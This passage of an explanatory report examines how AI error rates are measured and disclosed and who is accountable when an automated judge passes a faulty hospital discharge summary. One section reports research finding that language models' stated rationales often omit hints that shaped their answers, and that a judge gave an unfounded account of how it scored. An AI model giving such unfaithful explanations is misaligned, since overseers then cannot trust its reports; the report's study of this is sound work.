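Claiming with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. At ten minutes per summary, this would take about 25 physicians a year of full-time work, or 50,000 hours in total. Having an AI screen the summaries first makes the work feasible, but nobody counts the errors that the AI misses.

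Those misses would not greatly change the error rate unless the screening AI were very poor. If it caught 80% of severe errors, a measured rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean a true rate of 1 in 80,000. For the true rate to be 1 in 1,000, the AI would have to miss 99% of them. However, its sensitivity is hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of severe errors, the company would need to test it on 59 genuine ones and have it catch them all. At the advertised rate, the company would have to search about 5.9 million summaries to find that many. The company had generated about 5.4 million by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

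None of this shows that the advertised rate was false. The company had enough summaries to draw a sample of 300,000, and it could have inserted errors to test its screening AI. But to judge the claim, a hospital would have needed to know the definition of "severe", the sample size, the AI's sensitivity and whether omissions counted. A summary that fails to mention that a blood thinner was stopped contains nothing invented, so a hallucination rate may not include it.

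The 2023 release also offered a different kind of evidence. A hospital's chief medical officer pointed to how few edits clinicians had made to the summaries. Clinicians may have made few edits because the summaries were good or because they had stopped reading them.

Pieces has since joined Smarter Technologies, and its product had generated more than 10 million clinical documents by September 2025, according to a company release on Business Wire.

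### A detector tested on the wrong texts

Workado sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI system wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a complaint against the company in April 2025. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, while customers submitted marketing content. On non-academic text, it was correct about 53% of the time.

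An FTC official said in the agency's press release that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That comparison depends on which texts were in the test. The press release gives 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, but the analysis describes it as the share of AI-generated text that the model classified correctly. Under the second description, 53% is a sensitivity, and the tool would match a coin toss only if it also mislabelled about half of all human writing. If it classified 98% of human texts correctly, its accuracy on an even mix of human and AI texts would be 75.5%. Classifying every human text correctly would raise that only to 76.5%, so the tool could not reach the advertised 98% on such a mix under either description.

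The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how effective its detectors are unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and notify eligible customers of the order. The proposed order required the company to describe the evidence on its website within a day of any new claim.

This goes further than a duty to publish definitions, because the evidence must exist before the advertisement. The evidence must also be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness", but the proposed order set no minimum number of test cases. If the company had tested its judge only on short surgical stays, the hospital would be in the same position as Workado's customers.

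### Legal research without hallucinations

LexisNexis promised lawyers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its research assistant, Lexis+ AI. An executive of Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model with the question.

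Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with more than 200 legal questions. They registered the questions beforehand, so they could not drop inconvenient ones later, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly said that a source supported a statement. The three specialist tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 but far more often than the advertising implied.

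The companies may have been counting something else. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the standard from *Casey*, a decision that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Casey* is a real case, and a link to it would open a genuine document, so LexisNexis's promise about linked citations could be literally true even if a lawyer lost an argument by relying on the answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes counting such faults by having evaluators check whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and at the relevant date, not only whether it exists.

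A tool can also have a low hallucination rate because it answers fewer questions in full. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about half as often as Westlaw's tool, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions. It hallucinated on at least 17% of all questions, and all of those were among the rest, which it answered in full. More than two in five of its full answers therefore contained hallucinations. The share was about one in five for Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of questions accurately.

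These results describe products from 2024. The benchmarking company Vals AI published a newer test in October 2025, with a different design.

| | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Hallucinated, incomplete and accurate answers | Weighted score: accuracy 50%, sources 40%, presentation 10% |
| Who counted | The researchers | Lawyers and law librarians, at least two per answer |
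| Standard | The law and the cited sources | Reference answers from law firms |
| Cases | More than 200 questions | 200 questions |
| Products | Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools, GPT-4 | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, ChatGPT |

In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the four AI products scored 74% to 78%, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. The evaluators didn't know which participant gave each answer, and Vals AI used no automated grader. This is good evidence that AI research tools can compete with lawyers on everyday questions. The lawyers' shorter answers sometimes lost points for leaving out elements of the reference answer, so part of the gap may reflect style. Scores fell by an average of 14 points when a question involved more than one jurisdiction's law.

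The test can't settle the dispute over Lexis and Westlaw because it included neither. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, so buyers see only the results that companies agreed to release. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one participant was its customer.

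Courts continue to find AI errors in filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tracker's counts can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident.

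### Automated grades for sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. For difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated evaluations rated 91% of an updated GPT-5's responses as meeting the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated responses on this topic found 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

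A reader can't combine these results into one measure of progress, because they come from different judges and use different models for comparison. OpenAI also reported that the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which is useful but doesn't measure the automated grader's accuracy. To interpret the 91%, a reader needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the grader caught 80% of bad responses and passed 95% of good ones, a measured failure rate of 9% would mean a true rate of about 5%. If it caught 60% and passed 99%, the true rate would be about 14%.

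OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.15% of users would produce the same figure even if nobody was at risk. The company warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement matter. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the problem exists on a large service than of the problem's exact size.

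### What readers understand

Correct figures can still mislead readers. Suppose the hospital tells its physicians that 5% of drafts are faulty, and that the judge flags 80% of faulty drafts and 5% of sound ones. About 46% of flagged drafts would then be faulty, but most people would not work that out from the figures given.

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with medical tests. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people do better with natural frequencies, which are plain counts from one group of cases. For example, of 10,000 drafts, 500 are faulty, and the judge flags 400 of those along with 475 sound ones. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%, which still leaves about three-quarters of readers with the wrong answer. The hospital should therefore do the calculation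 itself and tell its physicians that about 1 in 90 passed drafts contains a fault.

In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, as companies may fear. They had 5,780 people read facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while vague wording reduced it more. The topics did not include AI or medicine, and a patient may react differently to uncertainty about a medicine list. Still, the results give the hospital no good reason to leave out a range, and some reason to prefer "between 6 and 19 in every 1,000" to "results may vary".

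Reporting uncertainty can also help people make decisions. In a 2024 randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues gave people sets of possible answers from conformal prediction, which are short when the model is confident and longer when it isn't. These participants classified more cases correctly than others who received sets of a fixed size with the same guaranteed chance of containing the right answer. In a follow-up, the sets helped more with some groups of cases than others, and equalising the guarantee across groups widened the difference. The hospital's judge has only two possible answers, so a set that contains both is an abstention. A ward physician who sees "undecided" on a draft knows to look at it more closely, whereas a forced "pass" would hide the uncertainty. But the hospital should check whether this helps equally with the drafts of patients who needed an interpreter.

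### Who writes the explanation

Developers usually write the documents that accompany their systems. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state a model's intended use and its performance under different conditions, including for different groups of people. Workado's customers could have learned from such a card that the model was trained on academic text. But a card for the language model behind the hospital's judge would not cover the hospital's rubric or threshold, so the hospital needs a separate card for the judge as used there.

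Requiring a document does not ensure that its readers can use it. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) asked 194 participants in a graduate software course to explain a hypothetical device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The device would let nurses or volunteers examine people at home or in mobile clinics. Each participant spent about eight hours writing general information about the device and an explanation of an individual result.

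In the first experiment, every participant received a transparency policy as guidance. Some got one sentence from a White House document, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. Some versions gave the policy's purpose as helping people work with the AI system, some gave it as protecting their dignity, and some gave no purpose. These differences in the policy had little effect, and participants often ignored it. In the second experiment, Nahar and colleagues enforced the policy more strictly and specified that nurses or volunteers would read the handbook and patients would read the handout. Participants then met more of the formal requirements, but most explanations still suited neither medical staff nor patients. Many used medical jargon or technical charts that made sense mainly to other developers.

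The participants were students without access to designers or clinicians, and the researchers, not patients, assessed the explanations. A medical device company with specialist staff might do better. But the participants had already attended lectures and a lab session on explaining AI, so a little training was not enough. Nahar and colleagues also report that end users seldom want detailed technical explanations and would rather know that a model is in use, what data it uses and whether a third party has audited it.

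### Error rates required by law

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires many online services to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. The reports must describe any automated tools the services use and give indicators of their accuracy and "possible rate of error". Very large platforms must also break these indicators down by official EU language, which can reveal when a tool works well in English but badly in Maltese.

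The Article doesn't define an error, so the error rate a platform reports depends greatly on the definition it chooses. Suppose a platform's automated tool removes 1 million posts. Users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 20,000 posts. The platform could report an error rate of 2%, the share of removals that it reversed, or 40%, the share of appeals that succeeded. The first figure counts every removal without an appeal as correct, and the second covers only the removals that users contested. Neither includes harmful posts that the tool left online. To estimate both kinds of error, the platform would need people to review random samples of removed posts and of posts that stayed up.

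The hospital could make the same mistake by reporting how often physicians overrule the judge's flags. That figure would be 54%, and it would leave out all 100 faulty drafts that the judge passed.

### A statement for the hospital

The hospital could give its ward physicians the following statement, here with invented results:

> An AI model, the "automated judge", compares each AI-drafted discharge summary with the patient's record and marks it "pass" or "flag". Between April and June 2026, three physicians with no ties to the company that sells the judge checked 1,250 randomly chosen passed summaries against everything this hospital holds on the patient, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found faults in 14 summaries, or about 11 in every 1,000; the true figure is probably between 6 and 19. A fault is a false statement or a missing detail that the family doctor needs. Among summaries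 known to be faulty, the judge caught 80 of 100 overall, but only 30 of 50 for patients who needed an interpreter. These results apply to the versions of the judge and the drafting system in use in June 2026, and the hospital will repeat the checks when either changes. A passed summary can still contain a fault, so the signing physician should always check the medicine list.

| Part of the statement | Mistake it prevents |
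|---|---|
| What the judge does | Believing that "pass" means another physician has read the draft |
| Who checked, how many summaries and against what | Relying on the seller's own count, on another hospital's patients or on the same incomplete record that the judge saw |
| Faults per 1,000 passed summaries, with a range | Reading 94% agreement as a measure of safety, overlooking omissions or treating an estimate as exact |
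| Results for patients who needed an interpreter | Assuming that the average applies to everyone |
| Versions and repeat checks | Applying an old result to a new model |
| Instruction to check the medicine list | Treating a pass as permission to sign without reading |

To keep the three physicians from guessing the verdicts, the hospital would have to mix some flagged summaries into the pile.

The statement is too long for patients, who are better served by the responsible physician's name and a phone number. Before giving the statement to the wards, the hospital should ask some physicians to read it and estimate how many of the next 1,000 passed summaries will contain a fault. Anyone who answers 200 has confused the share of faults that the judge misses with the share of passed summaries that are faulty. If several physicians make that mistake, the hospital should move the sentence about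 catching 80 out of 100 faults to a separate page for buyers and regulators.

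## What accountability requires of a judging procedure

In its statement, the hospital tells ward physicians how often a passed summary contains a fault, but not who is accountable for it. Suppose the ward halved a patient's dose of a blood thinner, from 5 mg to 2.5 mg twice a day, because her kidney function had declined. The drafting system copied the old dose from the admission notes, the automated judge passed the draft, and the ward physician signed it. The family doctor prescribed 5 mg, and three weeks later she was back in hospital with a serious bleed.

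### An actor and a forum

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court. The bleed could bring the hospital before a civil court, a regulator and its own board, and the physician before a disciplinary tribunal. Each would apply its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

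Accountability is easily confused with responsibility, liability, transparency and explanation. The physician may be responsible for the error, meaning at fault, even if nobody ever asks about it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, and people often confuse it with responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. If the hospital's insurer pays the patient under a confidential settlement, the hospital has met its liability without explaining anything. Transparency means making information available, such as the judge's sensitivity. Bovens considers it a prerequisite for accountability, but no particular forum has to examine what the hospital publishes. An explanation of why the judge passed the draft can be accurate without anyone deciding whether the hospital should have relied on that judge.

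Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for LLM applications and found that the literature often treats these ideas as interchangeable. They also write that organisations routinely deploy LLMs without a named person who answers for them, a record of how each output was produced, or a way to correct errors.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences or only that the actor report, justify and debate its conduct. Bovens includes consequences because they distinguish being held to account from volunteering information. Hospitals have reason to be wary of consequences, since staff who fear punishment may stop reporting errors. But Bovens's definition requires only that consequences be possible, and they can be informal, fall on the organisation or even be rewards.

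An automated judge can't be the actor in this relationship, because it has no duties and nothing to lose. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) objects to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" for this reason, arguing that the phrase places responsibility on the technology instead of its developers, owners and operators. The hospital can, however, make the judging procedure accountable, which includes both the judge and the people who choose it, configure it and act on its verdicts.

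### How computing obscures blame

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues applied them to machine learning in 2022. All four could arise in the case of the wrong dose.

The barrier of "many hands" arises when so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell who caused a failure. In a hospital, for example, one company may have trained the language model, another written the judge's instructions, physicians written the rubric, a manager set the threshold and the ward physician signed off. Cooper and colleagues point out that machine learning increases the number of contributors, because developers build on ready-made models that many other people worked on. They still regard tracing a harm to its source as a solvable technical problem.

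Developers can also dismiss an error as a "bug" that nobody could have prevented. This excuse is more plausible for statistical systems, which people expect to make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can describe any misdiagnosis as part of the other 6%. The company that sells the hospital its judge could likewise say that it promised a sensitivity of 80% and that this draft was among the 20% of faulty drafts it expected the judge to miss.

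That defence fails if the company or the hospital should have known that the judge was much worse at finding wrong doses than other faults. Suppose 60 of the 500 faulty drafts contain a wrong dose. The judge catches 24 of these and 376 of the other 440, so its sensitivity is 80% overall but only 40% for wrong doses. An expected error rate explains why the judge misses some faulty drafts, but it doesn't justify using the judge for medicine lists.

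The third barrier is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a bullet for a death it helped cause but did not intend. The fourth is ownership without liability, where software companies keep the rights to a product but disclaim responsibility for it in their terms of service. The judge's seller might state in its contract that clinicians remain responsible for every summary. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive narrows this gap by treating software as a product, but covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

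### From the definition to the requirements

Each part of Bovens's definition implies something that the hospital needs to have in place before an error occurs.

| Part of the relationship | What the judging procedure needs |
|---|---|
| An actor with an obligation | A named owner |
| Conduct that the actor can explain | A fixed, versioned procedure and a record that allows a re-run |
| Justification | Reasons that people can check |
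| Questions from a forum | A way to contest a verdict |
| Judgement and consequences | Correction of similar cases, and consequences for those who could have prevented the error |

### A named owner

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. The forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its most senior official, any member of the organisation, or each person in proportion to their contribution. Holding the whole organisation to account is usually best for a patient seeking compensation, who then doesn't have to work out which employee or supplier made the mistake.

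But someone has to answer questions on the hospital's behalf, so the hospital should name one person who approved the judge and has the authority to change its threshold or switch it off. This shouldn't be the ward physician, who controls none of those things. If nobody is named, the ward may send a patient's family to the IT department, which may send them on to the seller.

The owner must also be able to defend the hospital's choices. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that setting a detection threshold is an accountability decision as well as a technical one, because it trades missed errors against false alarms. They want the reasons for it recorded. The owner would have to explain why the hospital used a judge that missed 60% of wrong doses, or admit that nobody had measured this.

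### A fixed procedure and a record of each verdict

The hospital next has to establish what the judge did. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that courts and legislators developed their oversight methods for human decision-makers, and that these methods often fail with computers. It proposes that an organisation should be able to prove it applied one fixed rule to everyone, even if it has good reasons to keep the rule secret.

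The proof relies on two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a string of characters that the hospital computes from its rules and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the rules, but it would no longer match them if anyone changed a word. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets an outsider verify that the committed rules, applied to a record committed in the same way, produced the announced verdict, without revealing the rules or the record. According to an abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the resulting logs let the public check that an organisation made all its decisions under the same policy.

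Such proofs require a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. The hospital could get much of the benefit by depositing a sealed copy of its instructions, rubric, threshold and model version with an outside body, and letting an auditor open it after an accident. The hospital would also store the draft, the exact notes the judge received, the output and the time for each verdict.

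In the case of the wrong dose, this record would show whether the judge received the order that halved the dose. If it didn't, the fault lies in the selection of notes. If it did, the hospital can run the same version again on the same material. A language model's output can vary between runs, so one repetition is weak evidence. If the judge passes the draft in 98 of 100 runs, it reliably misses this error. If it passes the draft in only 55, the verdict was close to chance, and the judge should probably have abstained.

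A re-run is impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the model, so the hospital's contract should require the supplier to keep old versions available. The record also has to last long enough. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which would cover a bleed after three weeks but not a claim that arrives two years later.

The hospital could prove that it followed a fixed rule even if the rule was bad. For example, a judge that consistently overlooks halved doses would still meet this requirement.

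### Reasons that people can check

Suppose the judge had explained its passing verdict by writing that all medicines and doses matched the record. The ward physician could have confirmed this only by repeating the whole check. If the judge had instead written "5 mg twice daily, from the admission list of 3 March", the physician could have seen at once that it had used an old list.

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explores a judging procedure for an imaginary clinic that assesses patients before surgery. One AI agent writes a summary of the risks, several specialist agents write their own, and a judge compares them. The specialists must quote the patient's record word for word so that a person can trace each claim to its source. But the quotations were hard to match with the summaries because the records were complex, so human review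 could still take time.

The explanation for a judge's score can also appear more exact than it is. Clegg and colleagues asked the model how it calculated "coverage", the share of the specialists' risks that the first agent had also found. The model answered that it divided the number of matched items by the total. But the instructions it had written for the judge contained no such formula, and they allowed for different wordings of the same risk. Nobody could tell from the explanation whether the judge had counted anything or had just produced a plausible number.

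### A rationale may not be the cause of the verdict

Clegg and colleagues write that judges often construct their rationales after the fact, so a safety case can't treat those rationales as causal explanations. Their example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know what influenced an answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues placed hints in multiple-choice questions, for example by making "A" the right answer in every worked example. The hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. Only one of 426 explanations supporting a hinted answer mentioned the hint. Models that reason at length before answering acknowledge hints more often, but still not often enough. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that when the models used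 a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

These models were answering questions, not judging other systems' work, and newer models may behave differently. But Shergadwala's judges repeated their verdicts while changing their justifications, which is a direct reason to doubt rationales in judging too. A hospital shouldn't assume its judge is an exception without testing it.

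A rationale can still be useful if the hospital treats it as a claim about the record rather than an explanation of the verdict. Anyone can check whether the admission list says 5 mg, whatever led the judge to mention it. To find out what caused the verdict, the hospital can change one thing and run the judge again. If removing the admission list makes the judge flag the draft, the old list was probably misleading it. If the judge still passes the draft, it may not be comparing doses at all.

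### Where the burden of proof falls

Clegg and colleagues argue that when an LLM takes over a task where mistakes can injure someone, the "burden of proof" moves to the points where a person or a machine evaluates its output. To demonstrate that its summaries are safe, the hospital has to show that its checks detect the errors that could harm patients, rather than point to a good drafting model or a clever way of searching the record.

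Their clinic shows how a score can fail to do this. Some patients once received bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs permanently vulnerable to high levels of oxygen, which anaesthetists routinely give during surgery. The judge's score gives 30% of the weight to coverage, 30% to critical risks and 40% to three other qualities. Suppose the first agent finds nine of ten risks but misses the bleomycin. The scoring rules then limit its mark for critical risks to 40%, but with full marks for the three other qualities, its total is still 79 out of 100, in the "medium" band. Clegg and colleagues therefore cap the total at 69 after a major omission and send the case to a person. If the specialist agent misses the bleomycin too, the cap never applies and the score can be 100.

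They set out what evidence they think a hospital needs, but they don't report how often their system missed such risks, so the paper doesn't test whether judges can provide that evidence. Their advice to use ordinary code wherever a calculation allows it would have helped the patient with the bleed. A short program could have compared the 5 mg in the draft with the 2.5 mg in the current order, the same way every time, though it would still need to recognise different names for the same medicine. The York team found a similar difficulty when one agent rewrote "arterial oxygen saturation" as "SpO₂".

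### A way to contest the verdict

Suppose the patient's daughter had noticed before the bleed that the ward gave her mother 2.5 mg tablets but the new prescription said 5 mg. If she had rung the hospital and a clerk had run the judge again, it would probably have returned another pass. Her challenge should go to someone who can read the medication orders, doesn't rely on the judge and can correct the summary that day. That person should also explain their findings to the family, who can then take the matter further if they disagree.

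The family doctor needs the same route, and may be more likely to notice that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys.

An invitation to report errors can also be used against patients. Cooper and colleagues warn that when people affected by a system help design it, others may shift blame to them if it causes harm. The hospital could do the same here by arguing that the patient was asked to check her medicine list and didn't complain. The phone line should give patients extra protection without making them responsible for the hospital's check.

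### Correction of similar cases

The bleed injured one patient, but the judge's weakness affects many others. Cooper and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether an account is owed to the person harmed or to everyone exposed to the same risk. A hospital can answer to both by explaining the error to the patient and then looking for similar errors.

With the figures above, the judge passed 36 drafts with a wrong dose, including this patient's. Some of the other 35 patients may now be taking the wrong dose without having been harmed. Once the hospital knows what kind of error the judge missed, it can use a program to compare the doses in all 9,125 passed summaries with the medication orders. A pharmacist can then review the mismatches, and the hospital can call the family doctors concerned. The hospital can do this only if it kept the records and knows which summaries the faulty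 version judged.

### Consequences

Consequences should reach those who could have prevented the error. If the only consequence is a warning to the ward physician, the seller has no reason to improve the judge, and the managers have no reason to reconsider how they use it. The hospital's board could stop using the judge for medicine lists until tests show that it catches wrong doses, and the contract could require the seller to refund fees if its claim about the judge's sensitivity was false.

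The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who can expose mismanagement but usually rely on parliament to enforce a remedy. Similarly, an ombudsman for patients could publish a report that forces the board to act.

### When a signature only moves the blame

A medical tribunal normally asks what an individual physician did. Bovens considers this morally better than punishing people for their position, because each person answers for their own contribution. But this approach also focuses attention on whoever signed the summary, even if others made the error likely.

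Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human can take the blame, which protects the technology, despite having had little control over it. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a relief valve the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it was actually stuck open. A "pass" can similarly mislead a ward physician, because it shows only that the judge returned a verdict, not that the draft is right.

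In its statement, the hospital instructs physicians to check the medicine list in every passed summary. Their working conditions determine whether this makes them a safeguard or a crumple zone. If each check takes a minute, the hospital has to provide about 152 hours of physician time for 9,125 summaries. It also has to put the current medication orders next to the draft, because a physician who sees only the admission list will confirm the wrong dose. And physicians must be able to refuse to sign, even if this delays a discharge when the ward needs the bed. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature often calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

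A person who signs off on an automated judgment without the time, information and authority to review it properly mainly becomes someone to blame if it is wrong. Ben Green reached a similar conclusion in 2022 after examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people often can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make flawed systems seem legitimate.

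The hospital can test whether physicians actually review passed drafts by counting how often they correct them. About 1.1% of these drafts are faulty, so physicians who fully checked 500 would expect to find five or six faults, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.4%. If a ward's physicians have signed 500 passed drafts without a correction, they are almost certainly not checking them fully, and automation bias may be one cause. More time or a better screen might help, and a tribunal should consider whether the hospital had offered either.

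### MedJUDGE's requirements by level of risk

The MedJUDGE framework proposed by Li and colleagues bases a hospital's obligations on how directly a judge's errors could affect patients. Its three accountability requirements become stricter as the risk rises.

| Requirement | Low risk, such as research | Moderate risk, such as checking record summaries | High risk, such as medication alerts that guide prescribing |
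|---|---|---|---|
| Expert validation | Panel from one site | Specialists from several sites | Several institutions, with replication |
| Monitoring | Fixed versions and logged dates | Recalibration every quarter | Continuous statistical monitoring and sentinel cases |
| Documents | Model card | Validation package | Contact with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an audit trail |

A judge of discharge summaries seems to belong in the middle column, where a person must verify the output before any clinical use. The invented hospital doesn't clearly meet that condition, because its physicians only skim the drafts that pass. The classification is also debatable, because a family doctor prescribes from the medicine list, so a wrong dose that the judge misses can affect treatment almost as directly as a faulty alert. The classification matters because the framework's summary lists an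 audit trail only for high-risk uses, although its text recommends audit logs more generally. A hospital that followed the summary might not be able to work out why the judge passed the wrong dose.

Li and colleagues advise adding expert reviewers until each new one changes a measure of agreement by less than about 0.05. They also suggest a formal review if people override more than 15% of the judge's verdicts, but they cite no evidence for that threshold. They describe the framework's limits for bias and error as preliminary.

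The override limit also needs to specify whether it applies to flags or to all verdicts. The hospital's physicians overrule 54% of the judge's flags, which would trigger a review immediately, but those overrides are less than 5% of all 10,000 verdicts, too few to trigger one. Neither figure would have revealed the problem with doses, because nobody overrode the pass that led to the bleed.

### Teachers' scores in Houston

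Courts have already dealt with scores that the people affected could not check. The school district in Houston, Texas, used software from the company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. It then used these scores in decisions to dismiss teachers. SAS kept its methods secret from the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it didn't verify the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own.

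In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. The US Constitution requires a public body to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a protected interest, such as a teacher's right to a job under contract. The court reasoned that teachers who couldn't check their scores had no meaningful way to show that a dismissal rested on a mistake. It rejected the argument that using the scores at all was irrational. In a settlement later that year, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

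The case also illustrates why correction has to be possible. The district had told teachers that fixing one score would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The court criticised the system's "house-of-cards fragility".

The decision applies to a discharge summary only by analogy. It came from one trial court, before any final judgment, and it concerned public employees' jobs, while the patient's complaint is about an injury. The analogy would be much closer if a public hospital used the judge's flags to rate its physicians and dismissed one for having too many. In either situation, a hospital that buys a judge with secret instructions and never tests it is in much the same position as the school district.

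### Error rates in US courts

If the patient sues, the hospital may want to use the automated judge's pass as evidence that the summary was carefully checked. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to be based on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that trial judges can consider, including the method's "known or potential rate of error" and whether anyone has tested it.

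These rules already apply to an automated judge if an expert relies on its verdicts. A trial judge could ask how often the automated judge misses wrong doses, and the hospital would struggle to answer if it knew only the automated judge's overall sensitivity. But patients usually bring malpractice claims in state courts, which have their own rules of evidence. Many states follow *Daubert*, while courts in others ask mainly whether experts in the field generally accept the method.

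A party might also present a machine's output without an expert witness. Proposed Federal Rule 707 would require such output to meet the same standards as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until 16 February 2026. The rule couldn't take effect before December 2027.

If it did, the proposal would apply directly to a hospital that submitted the pass by itself as proof that the dose was right. It would matter less if the hospital submitted the pass only to show what the physician saw before signing, because the verdict's accuracy would not be at issue. The proposal governs what a court may hear, and would not oblige the hospital to keep records or explain the verdict to the patient.

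### European rights to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

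A physician's signature may not be enough to take the discharge summary outside these rules. The same court decided in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. European data protection authorities also require more than token human involvement, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. If physicians sign whatever the automated judge passes, a patient could therefore argue that the judge made the decision. The hospital could reply that the judge evaluated a text and decided nothing about the patient. Neither court case involved a judge of AI outputs, so it is uncertain which argument would succeed.

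Article 86 of the EU AI Act is more specific, giving people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers may argue that it already applies. It will probably have little practical effect until the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk also apply.

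Even then, the right probably won't help the patient with the bleed. It covers only decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, which includes the triage of emergency patients but not the checking of discharge summaries. A judge that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device would also not be covered, unless Annex III lists its use. The patient would have to rely on data protection law, medical law and whatever the hospital had promised to explain.

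## Who checks the evaluators

The patient with the bleed has little legal right to an explanation of the judge's verdict, so her protection depends largely on whoever tested the judge before the hospital used it. Suppose the company that sells the judge hired an independent evaluator, which certified that the judge catches 80% of faulty drafts. That certificate is no more reliable than the evaluator, which can be outside the company and still depend on it for money, data and permission to publish.

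### What independence consists of

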